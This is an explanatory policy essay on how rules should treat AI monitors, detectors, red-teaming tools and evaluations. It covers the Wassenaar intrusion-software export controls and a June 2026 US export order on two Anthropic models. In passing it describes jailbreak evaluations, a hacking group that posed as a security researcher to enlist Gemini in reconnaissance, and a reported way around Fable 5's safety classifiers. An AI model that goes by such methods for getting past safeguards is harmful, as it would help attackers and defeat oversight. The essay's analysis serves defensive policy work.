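# How AI rules should treat oversight and safety tools compared with the systems they check

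## What oversight tools are and how a rule can treat them

Companies, researchers and regulators check AI systems largely with other software. Some programs monitor a chatbot while people use it, while others attack a model before release to find its weaknesses or score its answers on a set test. These programs are oversight tools, and the AI systems they monitor or test are the checked systems. As governments write rules for AI systems, they also have to decide whether to regulate the tools less strictly than the checked systems, equally strictly, or more strictly. The decision is hard because the tools differ widely and because anyone, including an attacker, can run a program that finds weaknesses and use the results.

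### Four kinds of tool

A monitor watches a system while it runs and flags or blocks unwanted behaviour. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs monitors to find customers who use Claude for hacking. It has reported on 832 accounts that it banned for this between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators found these accounts.

A detector sorts content or behaviour into classes. Pangram, a commercial detector, labels a text as human-written, AI-assisted or fully AI-generated. NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, used it in 2026 to screen submissions to its position paper track.

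Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults before someone hostile does. Microsoft (2024) released PyRIT, a free program for red-teaming generative AI. Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024) designed it to work with any model, and anyone can download the code.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) describes software that runs 25 test cases on a chatbot, has a second language model judge whether each one got past the chatbot's safety training, and writes a report. The researchers ran it on nine recent models and found all nine vulnerable to some degree. Because the test cases are attacks, this kind of evaluation is close to red-teaming. The difference is that an evaluation repeats the same test so that people can compare results, while a red team tries whatever might work.

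### How the tools cause harm

The most obvious harm is that someone uses the tool to attack a system they have no right to attack. Most of this risk comes from red-teaming tools and evaluations built from attacks. An AI-text detector such as Pangram probably couldn't be used to attack a chatbot.

Detectors and monitors are more likely to do harm by missing things. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports a test in which Pangram wrongly labelled only one of 5,000 human-written scientific abstracts as AI-generated. But it labelled many AI-rewritten abstracts as fully human, from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences. The rate also depended strongly on which version of a language model rewrote the abstracts, so a detector that works well this year may work badly on next year's models. An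 organiser who relies on the label can't notice these misses, because a missed abstract gets the same label as a human-written one. Evaluations have the same problem. The judging model in AVISE was right 92% of the time, which means about two wrong verdicts in a run of 25.

Tools can also leak data or fall into an attacker's hands. A monitor has to read the conversations it judges, and many testing tools hold passwords or access keys for the systems they test. The clearest recent case comes from ordinary software security. In March 2026 attackers hijacked Trivy, a widely used program that scans code for known weaknesses, and the European Commission received a tampered version through its normal updates. According to CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, the attackers used it to obtain a key to the Commission's cloud accounts and copied data belonging to websites of up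 to 71 clients, including names, email addresses and some email content. They also ran TruffleHog, a tool for finding exposed keys, to look for more.

The damage reached AI software too. LiteLLM is a program that lets companies send requests to more than 100 AI providers, and it typically stores a company's access keys for each provider it uses. LiteLLM's developers scanned their code with Trivy. The attackers stole a publishing key during one such scan and used it to release malicious versions of LiteLLM (Hartman and Johnson, 2026, *When the Security Scanner Became the Weapon*).

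### Lighter, equal or stricter duties

The best reason for lighter duties is that checking is a public good. When a tester finds a fault and the developer fixes it, everyone who uses the system is safer, including people who paid nothing for the test. Testers get only part of that benefit, so there is probably too little testing already, and a costly rule would reduce it further. Delay also does harm. Lempinen and colleagues want practitioners to find weaknesses before malicious actors exploit them, and a two-month wait for a permit gives attackers two more months to do so.

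This argument assumes that somebody can fix the fault. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that many of the best-known weaknesses in AI systems have no known fix, and they call for more careful disclosure for that reason. A public tool that attacks an unfixable weakness stays useful to attackers for as long as people use the system. Defenders still learn from it, for instance, not to trust the model with certain jobs, but the case for speed is weaker than for ordinary software.

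Supporters of equal duties can argue that anyone can easily claim to be a tester. In late 2025 APT31, a hacking group based in China, told Google's Gemini model "I'm a security researcher", said it was trying out a testing tool, and had the model analyse the results of tests against specific American targets. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the episode as blurring the line between a routine security assessment and hostile reconnaissance. Google disabled the group's accounts and other assets. A legal exemption for "testing tools" would invite anyone who sells attack software to make the same claim. A rule based on what a program can do, or on a measure of its size such as training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), gives nobody a reason to relabel a product. This argument is strong for red-teaming tools, which have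 the same abilities as an attacker, but much weaker for a detector that can only label text.

The case for stricter duties rests on reliance and access. People stop looking where a trusted tool has already looked, and they give it keys they would not give other software. Hartman and Johnson observe that in the Trivy attack the most diligent organisations, which scanned every new version of their software, "had the greatest exposure". But this supports a fairly narrow case for stricter duties. Trivy's users needed a secure update channel and a scanner with fewer keys. A researcher's test script that nobody else installs has no update channel to hijack, and it is hard to see why its author should have the same duties as a company whose product runs inside thousands of other companies.

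### Six ways to write the rule

A lawmaker who has settled on a position still has to choose a form for the rule, and the form often matters more than the position. The bluntest form excludes a tool by type. US export regulations, for example, exclude printed books, sheet music and children's painting books, whatever their content. As a result, a printed book of encryption code is exempt, but the same code on a disk is covered unless it meets further conditions.

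A lawmaker can instead exclude software by its purpose. The same regulations leave out software that comes from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. They also leave out some software that people share to develop published technical standards.

A rule can exempt authorised users while still applying to everyone else. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence, which an official must grant in advance, for foreign access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that two weeks later the department exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. Commerce withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export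 Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

A defence or safe harbour leaves a prohibition in place but protects people who meet stated conditions from punishment. An accused person raises a defence in court, while a safe harbour is a promise made in advance, by law or by contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a safe harbour for people who test AI models in good faith under disclosed rules of engagement, an agreed statement of what the tester may do. It would protect testers from lawsuits and account suspension only if they could show that they kept to the conditions. Developers could promise much of this by contract without waiting for a legislature.

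The remaining option is to add duties, such as publishing error rates, securing updates or reporting break-ins. The Commission had a reporting duty when the attackers used Trivy against it, because EU institutions must report significant incidents to CERT-EU within 24 hours of becoming aware of them. That duty applied to the Commission as a user of the scanner, but a lawmaker could also place duties on the scanner's maker.

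### Export licences and deemed exports

An export licence is a government document that permits a specific export transaction. About 95% of items exported from the United States don't need one, according to the International Trade Administration's *U.S. Export Licenses*. Whether an item needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs the system for goods with both civilian and military uses, keeps a list of controlled items. It can also tell a single company, in a confidential letter, that it now needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the June 2026 order as a letter of this kind.

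Under BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the export regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer in California shows a controlled source file to an Indian colleague on a US work visa, the company may need the same licence as if it had sent the file to India. BIS's *Deemed Exports* confirms that the rule does not apply to US citizens, permanent residents or "protected individuals".

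Sharing software can be a deemed export only if it is shared as source code, the version programmers write and read, rather than object code, the version a computer runs. The regulations do not cover published software, with narrow exceptions for some encryption programs and for files that make gun parts. Posting a program on a public website with no limits on passing it on counts as publishing it. It is less clear whether an export occurs when a foreign user types a question into a model that stays on the company's own servers. Mayer Brown notes that industry has relied on BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 for the view that remote use of cloud software is not an export.

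### One program, three holders

Suppose that a chatbot company's test team, an outside researcher, and a criminal each have a copy of a program that generates attacks on chatbots, much as PyRIT does. The code is identical, so a rule can only tell the holders apart by facts about them or about what they do.

| Form of rule | Developer's test team | Outside researcher | Criminal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
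| Exclude by type | Free to use it | Free to use it | Free to use it |
| Exclude by purpose | Free to use it | Free, if officials believe the stated purpose | Covered, unless a false purpose convinces officials |
| Exempt authorised users | Exempt | Covered, unless someone vets the researcher | Covered |
| Require a licence | Applies and probably gets one | Applies, waits, may give up | Never applies |
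| Safe harbour | Rarely needs it, having the owner's permission | Protected after keeping to the conditions | Unprotected |
| Add duties | Complies | Complies, with the least money to do so | Ignores them |

A rule that excludes tools by type cannot separate the three. A rule that controls tools by type has the same defect in reverse, as the export controls on intrusion software do. Intrusion software evades monitoring or defeats protections in order to take data or change how a program runs.

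Purpose is the difference that matters here, but officials can seldom observe it when the program changes hands. They have only the holder's account of it, and APT31 was able to give a plausible one. The research exclusion in US export law avoids this problem because it depends on publication instead of motive. That works well for a researcher who means to publish but badly for the developer's team, because software from research comes under the regulations once its owner decides to keep it proprietary, and a company may have sound reasons for not publishing its best attack tool.

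A list of authorised users separates the developer from the criminal but treats the outside researcher like the criminal. Excluding outside researchers is a loss. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, value outside testers partly because they reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest. A company's own staff cannot do that. Someone could vet researchers and add them to the list, but the result would depend on who vets them and how quickly.

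A licensing official considers the end user and the end use, so could in principle tell all three apart, but only reviews people who apply. If the program is free on a public website, as PyRIT is, US export law requires no licence from anyone, including the criminal. If it is private and on the control list, the developer may need a licence before showing the source code to a foreign member of its own test team, while a criminal with a stolen copy won't apply for one.

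The safe harbour is best at separating researchers from criminals, because a court can check whether the tester disclosed the rules of engagement, stayed within them and reported the results. It will not stop criminals who ignore the law, but prosecutors can still use the ordinary prohibition against them. The standard of good conduct is also not well settled. Sinha and colleagues find that AI red-teaming still lacks the formal procedures and disclosure habits that cybersecurity testers developed over decades, so a judge would have little to measure the researcher against.

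Added duties do not distinguish between holders of the program, and they probably work better when imposed on its maker than on everyone who has a copy. The maker can secure the updates once for every honest user, including a researcher who could not afford to do it alone.

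## The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software, 2013 to 2017

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to restrict exports of tools for breaking into computers. They wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. But security testers use many of the same tools, and the United States took eight years to adopt its own rule, after the agreement had been renegotiated.

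### The surveillance sales behind the controls

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on lists of weapons and dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, and each country then requires its exporters to apply for licences. The lists date from 1996, and members revise them every December by unanimous consent. The group includes the United States, Russia, Turkey and nearly all of the European Union. Hinck (2018) points out in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* that the group cannot bind its members. Each country writes the lists into its own law, and countries adopted the 2013 additions in noticeably different ways.

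Pressure for new controls came after the Arab uprisings of 2011, when archives from the fallen governments showed that Western companies had sold them surveillance and censorship technology. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) traces the new controls to two kinds of product. A French company had supplied a monitoring system to Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya, and France backed a control on systems that monitor whole networks. FinFisher, a commercial spyware program, had allegedly targeted 77 computers in Bahrain, some of which belonged to human rights lawyers, activists and politicians. Britain led on a control for this kind of spyware, which the Wassenaar members called "intrusion software".

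Leaked documents later gave a better idea of the market. Anderson (2015) lists clients of the Italian spyware company Hacking Team in *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce on Implementation of 2013 Wassenaar*, a joint submission with the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Human Rights Watch and three other groups. The clients included Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Uzbekistan, as well as Sudan and Russia, which were under sanctions.

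### What counts as intrusion software

The definition has two parts, and a program must meet both. First, it must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by "monitoring tools" or to defeat the "protective countermeasures" of a computer or other networked device. Monitoring tools include antivirus software, firewalls and intrusion detection systems. Protective countermeasures are techniques that ensure code runs safely. Examples in the official notes include sandboxing, which confines a program to a closed-off part of the computer, and address space layout randomisation, which shuffles where programs sit in memory so that an attacker can't predict their location.

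Second, the program must take or alter data on the device, make another program depart from its normal path and run instructions from outside, or both. For example, a malicious document might make a word processor run code the attacker chose. Phones and smart meters count as devices.

Several ordinary tools could fit this description, so the drafters excluded them by name:

- hypervisors, which run several virtual computers on one machine
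- debuggers, which let a programmer step through a program to find faults
- reverse-engineering tools, which help people work out how a finished program operates
- digital rights management software, which enforces copy protection
- tracking programs that manufacturers, administrators or users install to find or recover a device

The list does not include penetration-testing products, which attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, or the sealed environments where researchers run captured malware.

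The definition leaves out some malware but covers some harmless code. BIS, the US export licensing agency, said in 2015 that malware built only to destroy data or systems fell outside it. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, objected that it covered the usual harmless demonstration of a flaw, in which the researcher's code makes a vulnerable Windows program open the calculator.

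The controls probably do not cover a tool that attacks chatbots, such as PyRIT. A chatbot's safety training is not a technique for running code safely in the sense the official notes intend, and a chatbot that gives a forbidden answer has not run an outsider's code. An attack that makes an AI agent run commands on its owner's computer would come much closer to being covered.

### Controlling the tools around the software

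The members controlled systems, equipment and software "specially designed" or adapted to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, but not intrusion software itself. In FinFisher's case, the intrusion software is the hidden program on a victim's phone, and the controlled items are the products that create it, install it and send it instructions. The members also controlled the technical information needed to develop intrusion software, which export law calls "technology".

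British officials explained to Privacy International that a control on intrusion software itself would have hindered researchers who send each other malware samples. It might also have required anyone crossing a border with an infected laptop to have an export licence.

The scope of the controls depended heavily on the words "specially designed". Defenders also design software specially to communicate with malware, because they need to study it. The general notes to the Wassenaar lists gave them some protection by exempting software in the public domain and software that anyone can buy off the shelf and install without much help. That protection depended on whether each country kept the exemptions.

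### The US proposal of May 2015

BIS published its draft on 20 May 2015 as *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). The draft would have required a licence for every destination except Canada. It would have allowed almost none of the usual licence exceptions, which let exporters ship without applying, apart from one for exports to or on behalf of the US government. BIS also dropped the exemption for mass-market software, reasoning that most of the products in question contained encryption and so did not qualify for it anyway.

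BIS stated that the controlled items included penetration-testing products that use intrusion software to find weaknesses. Its description of controlled technology was even broader and covered "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers and network-capable devices". Read literally, that includes most of what a commercial security laboratory does.

Officials would have looked favourably on exports to most foreign subsidiaries of US companies, to business partners in certain friendly countries, and to the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They would have judged other applications case by case, considering human rights among other factors. But they would have applied a "policy of presumptive denial" to any item that had or supported "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". A zero-day exploit usually means code that takes advantage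 of a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. A rootkit is, roughly, software that hides itself deep inside a system. BIS defined neither term. It wanted the right to request the source code behind a product's controlled functions.

The agency admitted that it did not know what effect the rule would have. It asked companies how many more licences they would need, how many of those would be for deemed exports (showing controlled material to foreign nationals inside the United States), and whether the rule would harm legitimate research. Comments were due by 20 July.

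BIS then tried to ease concerns with an official FAQ, which Bratus quotes at length. In it, BIS confirmed that exploits, including zero-days, were not controlled. A researcher could freely share information about a flaw and how to look for it, but might need a licence to share information on how to build an exploit that reliably defeated a computer's protections. Companies would also need licences to send controlled tools to their own foreign offices. BIS expected few or no applications for the products that faced presumptive denial.

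### What the researchers objected to

Bratus's first objection was that an ordinary conversation about an unpublished attack could be a deemed export, because many of the graduate students in the Dartmouth group were foreign nationals. The exclusion for published work would not have helped much, because manufacturers often insist on confidentiality before they let researchers examine their products. Bratus had studied the security of "smart grid" electrical devices under those terms.

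Private reports to manufacturers had a similar problem. If a researcher in the United States found a flaw in a German company's software and wrote an exploit to prove it, the researcher could send the exploit without a licence under the FAQ. But an explanation of how the exploit worked might need a licence if nobody intended to publish it. Bratus argued that the company would then have to work out what the researcher already knew, and might write a patch that blocked that exploit but left the underlying flaw in place. This seems right, and it is a serious defect in a rule meant to improve security, because the explanation is usually the most useful part of a report.

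Critics also objected that the controls' wording could cover defensive tools. A malware sandbox runs captured malware and exchanges messages with it, so it is specially designed to communicate with intrusion software. Some testing programs generate exploits automatically to prove that a flaw is dangerous enough to fix. Cisco had released a tool that broke into the TeslaCrypt ransomware to recover victims' decryption keys, and Bratus thought the tool met every item in the definition.

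Iván Arce, a co-founder of Core Security Technologies, gave the clearest practical example, which Bratus quotes. A US company's foreign office wants to check 3,000 devices for a newly announced flaw. Headquarters owns Canvas, a commercial testing product that can run the check. Headquarters could apply for an export licence to send it there and wait days or weeks while attackers used the flaw, or run the test from the United States, which would probably mean loosening the foreign office's defences to let the traffic through.

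Bratus's claim that the rule would control the free tools Metasploit, Nmap and Scapy was one of the weaker objections, because US export law does not cover published software, so anyone could have gone on downloading them. A stronger objection is that the rule would have burdened people developing such tools privately, before release. The objections about private reports and foreign offices are harder to answer, because BIS's FAQ confirmed the facts behind them.

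### The case for a narrower rule

Anderson and the other signatories agreed with much of this criticism, but they still wanted controls on spyware. They asked BIS to restore the mass-market exemption, to issue broad, long-lasting licences for penetration-testing products going to buyers outside government, and to limit the control on technology to government buyers and to military or police uses. They also asked BIS to drop the language on zero-days and rootkits. People often announce a new flaw by releasing a module for a testing product, so a seller may be unable to stop its product from supporting zero-day exploits.

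The signatories wanted BIS to be tougher on the spyware that remained subject to export controls. They objected to favourable treatment for allied governments and proposed a presumption of denial for any buyer, in any country, with a record of human rights abuses.

The signatories looked at buyers mainly because technical descriptions do not distinguish the spyware trade from ordinary security work. Hacking Team's leaked emails included offers from companies that sell exploits. According to Anderson, those offers contained substantially the same information as a researcher's ordinary report of a serious flaw, but the contract and the customer were different. The signatories therefore suggested that officials ask for sales brochures, check whether a product was sold mainly to police and intelligence agencies, and find out whether the exporter had partnerships with spyware companies. FinFisher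 and Hacking Team marketed their products very differently from companies that sell testing software.

This is a good argument, but sellers can easily rewrite a brochure once they know that officials will read it. The signatories saw the risk of relabelling and wanted technical checks as well. They accepted that criminals might misuse testing tools, and thought other laws should deal with that.

Privacy International, which did not sign the joint submission, blamed the US draft more than the Wassenaar text. Britain had applied the same text since the start of 2015 and did not require licences for zero-days, reports of flaws, or programs that only scan for weaknesses. Privacy International thought the main problem with the US draft was that BIS had set aside exemptions that the Wassenaar members had written to protect research.

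The British experience shows that a country could read the text narrowly, but a testing company with customers in several countries cannot rely on one government's generous reading. Security companies including Symantec and FireEye told the US government that the definition itself was too broad.

### Renegotiation and the 2017 exclusions

BIS received almost 300 comments, and the Commerce Department withdrew the proposal. In March 2016, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker wrote that the United States would try to have the intrusion software controls removed. According to Hinck, the US delegation took technical experts from the security industry to that year's talks, but in December 2016 it failed to persuade the other members even to narrow the wording. Members of Congress from both parties urged the new administration to try again.

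It succeeded in December 2017. The members made three significant changes, which BIS later summarised in *Information Security Controls* (2021):

- They replaced "operation" and "communication with" by "command and control", so that the entry covered tools for the generation, command and control, or delivery of intrusion software.
- They excluded technology that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response".
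- They excluded programs that only deliver software updates with the permission of the system's owner or administrator.

The first change probably removed malware sandboxes from the controls, because they communicate with malware but do not direct it. It did less for programs that generate exploits automatically, because the controls still covered "generation."

The second change answered Bratus's point about private reports by excluding vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. Vulnerability disclosure means finding a flaw, reporting it to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, in order to get it fixed. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an attack with the people responsible for dealing with it. Both exclusions depend on purpose, but the drafters tied the purpose to a particular kind of recipient, which officials can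 check. The researcher in the earlier example could now send the German company a full explanation along with the exploit.

The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017) described "a few minor changes in wording". Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who had advised the US delegation, was much more positive. CyberScoop reported her view that researchers doing this work would no longer need to worry about licences to sell or share their tools abroad. The text does not go that far. The exclusion applies to the entry for technology but not the one for software, so a researcher who sent a colleague the testing product itself could still need a licence. Hinck also noted that the members had not changed the broad definition of intrusion software, and that legitimate tools with other uses might still fall under the controls.

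### The US rule of 2021

BIS published its new rule on 21 October 2021. The rule took effect on 7 March 2022, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Revised*. BIS adopted the 2017 wording and dropped the special review policy on zero-days and rootkits. It also created a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which lets companies export the controlled tools to most of the world without applying for a licence.

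The exception depends mostly on who the buyer is. It does not cover exports to a few embargoed destinations. It also generally excludes private buyers in two groups of countries, which include China, but it covers banks, insurers, medical institutions and foreign subsidiaries of US companies there, as well as exports for vulnerability disclosure and incident response. The limits on government buyers apply to a longer list of countries, including Israel and Taiwan, whose national incident response teams can receive tools for certain purposes.

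An exporter also loses the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool against a system without the owner's permission. The owner's permission matters too in the computer-crime exemptions that protect testers.

In May 2022 BIS rewrote the definition of a government buyer. The definition now covers telecoms companies in which a government holds at least 25% of the voting shares, according to eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*. Anderson and the other signatories had asked for something close to this in 2015, because some governments spy on people through telecoms companies they control.

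### One testing product under the three texts

Suppose a US company sells a program that security testers use to break into a client's network, evade antivirus software and control the captured machines from a console. Four buyers want it: a bank in Germany, a bank in China, a Chinese software company that wants to improve its general security, and a Chinese government ministry.

Under the 2015 proposal, all four sales need a licence. Officials might look favourably on the sale to the German bank if the bank counts as a business partner of the seller. But if users can load their own exploits, the product arguably supports zero-days, and the licence application faces presumptive denial. Showing the relevant source code to a foreign engineer at the seller's headquarters could also need a licence, as a deemed export.

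The 2017 text still covers the product, because the product's console commands and controls intrusion software. The new exclusions help the seller's researchers when they report a flaw to the company that can fix it, but do not exempt the product itself. Each country decides which buyers need a licence, and the United States had no rule of its own in force for these tools until 2022.

Under the 2021 rule, how a product is treated depends first on whether it has encryption functions. BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) explain that commercial testing products typically include encryption or password-cracking functions and that those products stay under the older encryption controls, so the new rule changed little for many sellers. The 2015 proposal would instead have moved the same products into the new category, where they would have lost the licence exception for encryption. The results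 below apply to products without such functions.

| Buyer | 2015 proposal | 2021 rule, for a product without controlled encryption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bank in Germany | Licence needed | No licence |
| Bank in China | Licence needed | No licence |
| Chinese software company | Licence needed | Licence needed, since general security improvement is not enough |
| Chinese ministry | Licence needed | Licence needed |

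The no-licence answers assume that the seller has no reason to expect misuse and that no other sanction applies.

BIS says that a tester who runs the program from a server in the United States is not exporting it, even if the client is abroad. A tester who takes it abroad on a laptop for a short job can usually rely on an exception for tools of the trade. The control does not cover scanners that find weaknesses without exploiting them, or testing tools that were not designed to avoid detection.

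The software company's case is the most awkward, because it may want the product for purely defensive reasons. BIS still thinks a government should review the sale first, since many buyers in China are not responsible for fixing anything. The review delays some honest buyers, but this is a far smaller burden than the 2015 proposal would have imposed on everyone outside Canada.

### Evidence of the effects

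The best-documented loss to research came in 2015, when Hewlett-Packard (HP) pulled out of the mobile version of Pwn2Own, a contest that pays researchers for breaking into popular products. HP had sponsored Pwn2Own through its Zero Day Initiative, and the mobile contest was due in Tokyo that November. SC Media's *HP pulls sponsorship of hacking contest over Wassenaar Arrangement* quotes HP on the "complexity of obtaining real-time import/export licenses", and reports that the company had spent more than $1 million researching the changes. Timing was difficult because a contestant might finish an exploit in Japan at the last minute, and the organisers would then carry it back to the United States on a memory stick.

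Dragos Ruiu, who organised the conference that hosted the contest, called HP's withdrawal as sponsor the "first bona fide research casualty" of the new wording (Ruiu, 2015, *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12)*). He planned to hold the contest anyway with other sponsors. HP was concerned about Japan's version of the controls, so its withdrawal shouldn't be counted as an effect of the US rule, which was still only a draft. HP had sponsored the contest in Vancouver that March. Ruiu's explanation, carried by MacSurfer, was that Canada's version was much clearer and simpler to follow.

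The Zero Day Initiative later brought its contest back to Tokyo. Gorenc (2017), in *Mobile Pwn2Own™ 2017 Returns to Tokyo*, announced it for 1 and 2 November 2017, with more than $500,000 in prizes. The members changed the Wassenaar text a month after the contest, so the new wording can't have been the reason for the return. Clearer national rules or better legal advice might have been enough.

Some of the fear came from misreading the control. Before the March 2015 contest, the Zero Day Initiative reportedly warned entrants by email that "exploits are export controlled items". Help Net Security's *Pwn2Own 2015* attributes the wording to Chaouki Bekrar, whose company Vupen sold exploits to governments. The Wassenaar members had deliberately left exploits themselves out of the control. When the organisers of a leading hacking contest misunderstand a rule, smaller research groups without lawyers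 will probably misunderstand it too, and they may quietly drop legal work.

Evidence that the controls restrained spyware companies is weaker. Privacy International reported in 2015 that Hacking Team said it was complying with the EU's version of the controls, and that German authorities had confirmed receiving applications to export spyware. So the controls did affect the companies they were meant for, but complying can mean applying for licences and getting them. A refused or revoked licence would be stronger evidence of restraint, though not conclusive, because the buyer could turn to a company in a country outside the Arrangement.

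The official figures do not help much either. BIS predicted in 2021 that its rule would lead to 170 extra licence applications a year, at a total paperwork cost of $2,520. It based 120 of these on past shipments of items in existing categories. The other 50 were for the new categories, which had no export records, so BIS estimated them from the value of all US exports of telecoms, computer and information technology services, about $55.7 billion. It multiplied that value by 12.1%, the share of all exports that need a licence, divided the result by an assumed $40,000 per shipment, and estimated that 0.03% of those shipments would need a licence application. BIS did not need to count any testing products for this estimate, and its cost figure leaves out legal advice, which was apparently HP's largest expense.

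No one seems to have established how much research people abandoned because of the controls, how many flaws stayed open longer as a result, or whether the controls reduced the number of activists whose phones or computers were infected.

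## The June 2026 US export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

BIS took almost seven years to turn its 2015 draft into a working rule, and the draft never stopped an American company from selling anything. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with a letter that took effect the day it arrived, then withdrew the restriction 18 days later. The model behind both products is very good at finding weaknesses in software, so the order cut off both people who defend computer systems and people who might attack them.

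### One model, two products

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, while Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

Fable 5's most important safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block the main model when a request or an answer looks dangerous. They block plainly harmful requests, such as asking for a chain of software exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as asking the model to find security flaws. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, a practice Anthropic calls a "safety margin". Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model,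 knowing that honest users would get more refusals.

Mythos 5 is both a hazard and a tool for defenders. Anthropic says it finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The same abilities could help a bank find holes in its own systems or help a criminal steal from it. Fable 5 has these abilities too, but classifiers restrict their use, so its danger depends largely on how well the classifiers work.

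### The executive order of 2 June

A week before the release, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The National Security Agency (NSA) runs the tests. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release.

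Developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a rejected May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14. The government and the developer then choose together which partners get early access.

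Some officials had compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", referring to the US agency that approves medicines. But Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that the signed text expressly rules out using it to create mandatory licensing or preclearance.

Publishing a test of hacking ability could help hackers and would let developers train their models to pass it. But when tests are secret, outside researchers can't check whether they measure the right things.

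None of this was in place when Anthropic released the two models, but the company had tested the safeguards with government help. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentions thousands of hours of red-teaming by its own staff, the US government, private firms and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models.

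### From the shutdown to the lifting

The events leading to the order began with a report from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, whose researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites media reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with senior officials. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, would not confirm this to a House committee. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

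Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before sending either model to any country or giving access to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

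The White House and Anthropic disagree about whether the company could have avoided the order. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort" after hours of begging Anthropic to cooperate. flyingpenguin's *Amazon Told the White House to Kill Anthropic Fable Model*, a blog post critical of the official account, reports Anthropic's version, in which the company was called at 1:30 pm and given 90 minutes to take the models down, with no details of the threat. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quotes one source who said that Anthropic at first dismissed the problem, and another, close to the company, who denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve it.

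Lutnick first eased the order two weeks later. In a letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed, so for the next few days some organisations could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while nobody could use the heavily guarded Fable 5. This makes sense only if officials trusted a list of known users more than they trusted the classifiers.

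On the same day, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. A second company was now restricting access by name, this time voluntarily.

Commerce lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic promised to find and fix security problems, to work on standards for later models and to tell the government about malicious use. Anthropic's own list of commitments is more detailed:

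- It will give government evaluators early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- It will quickly notify officials of significant ways around the safeguards, and share the fixes for independent testing.
- It will provide dedicated staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the whole industry.

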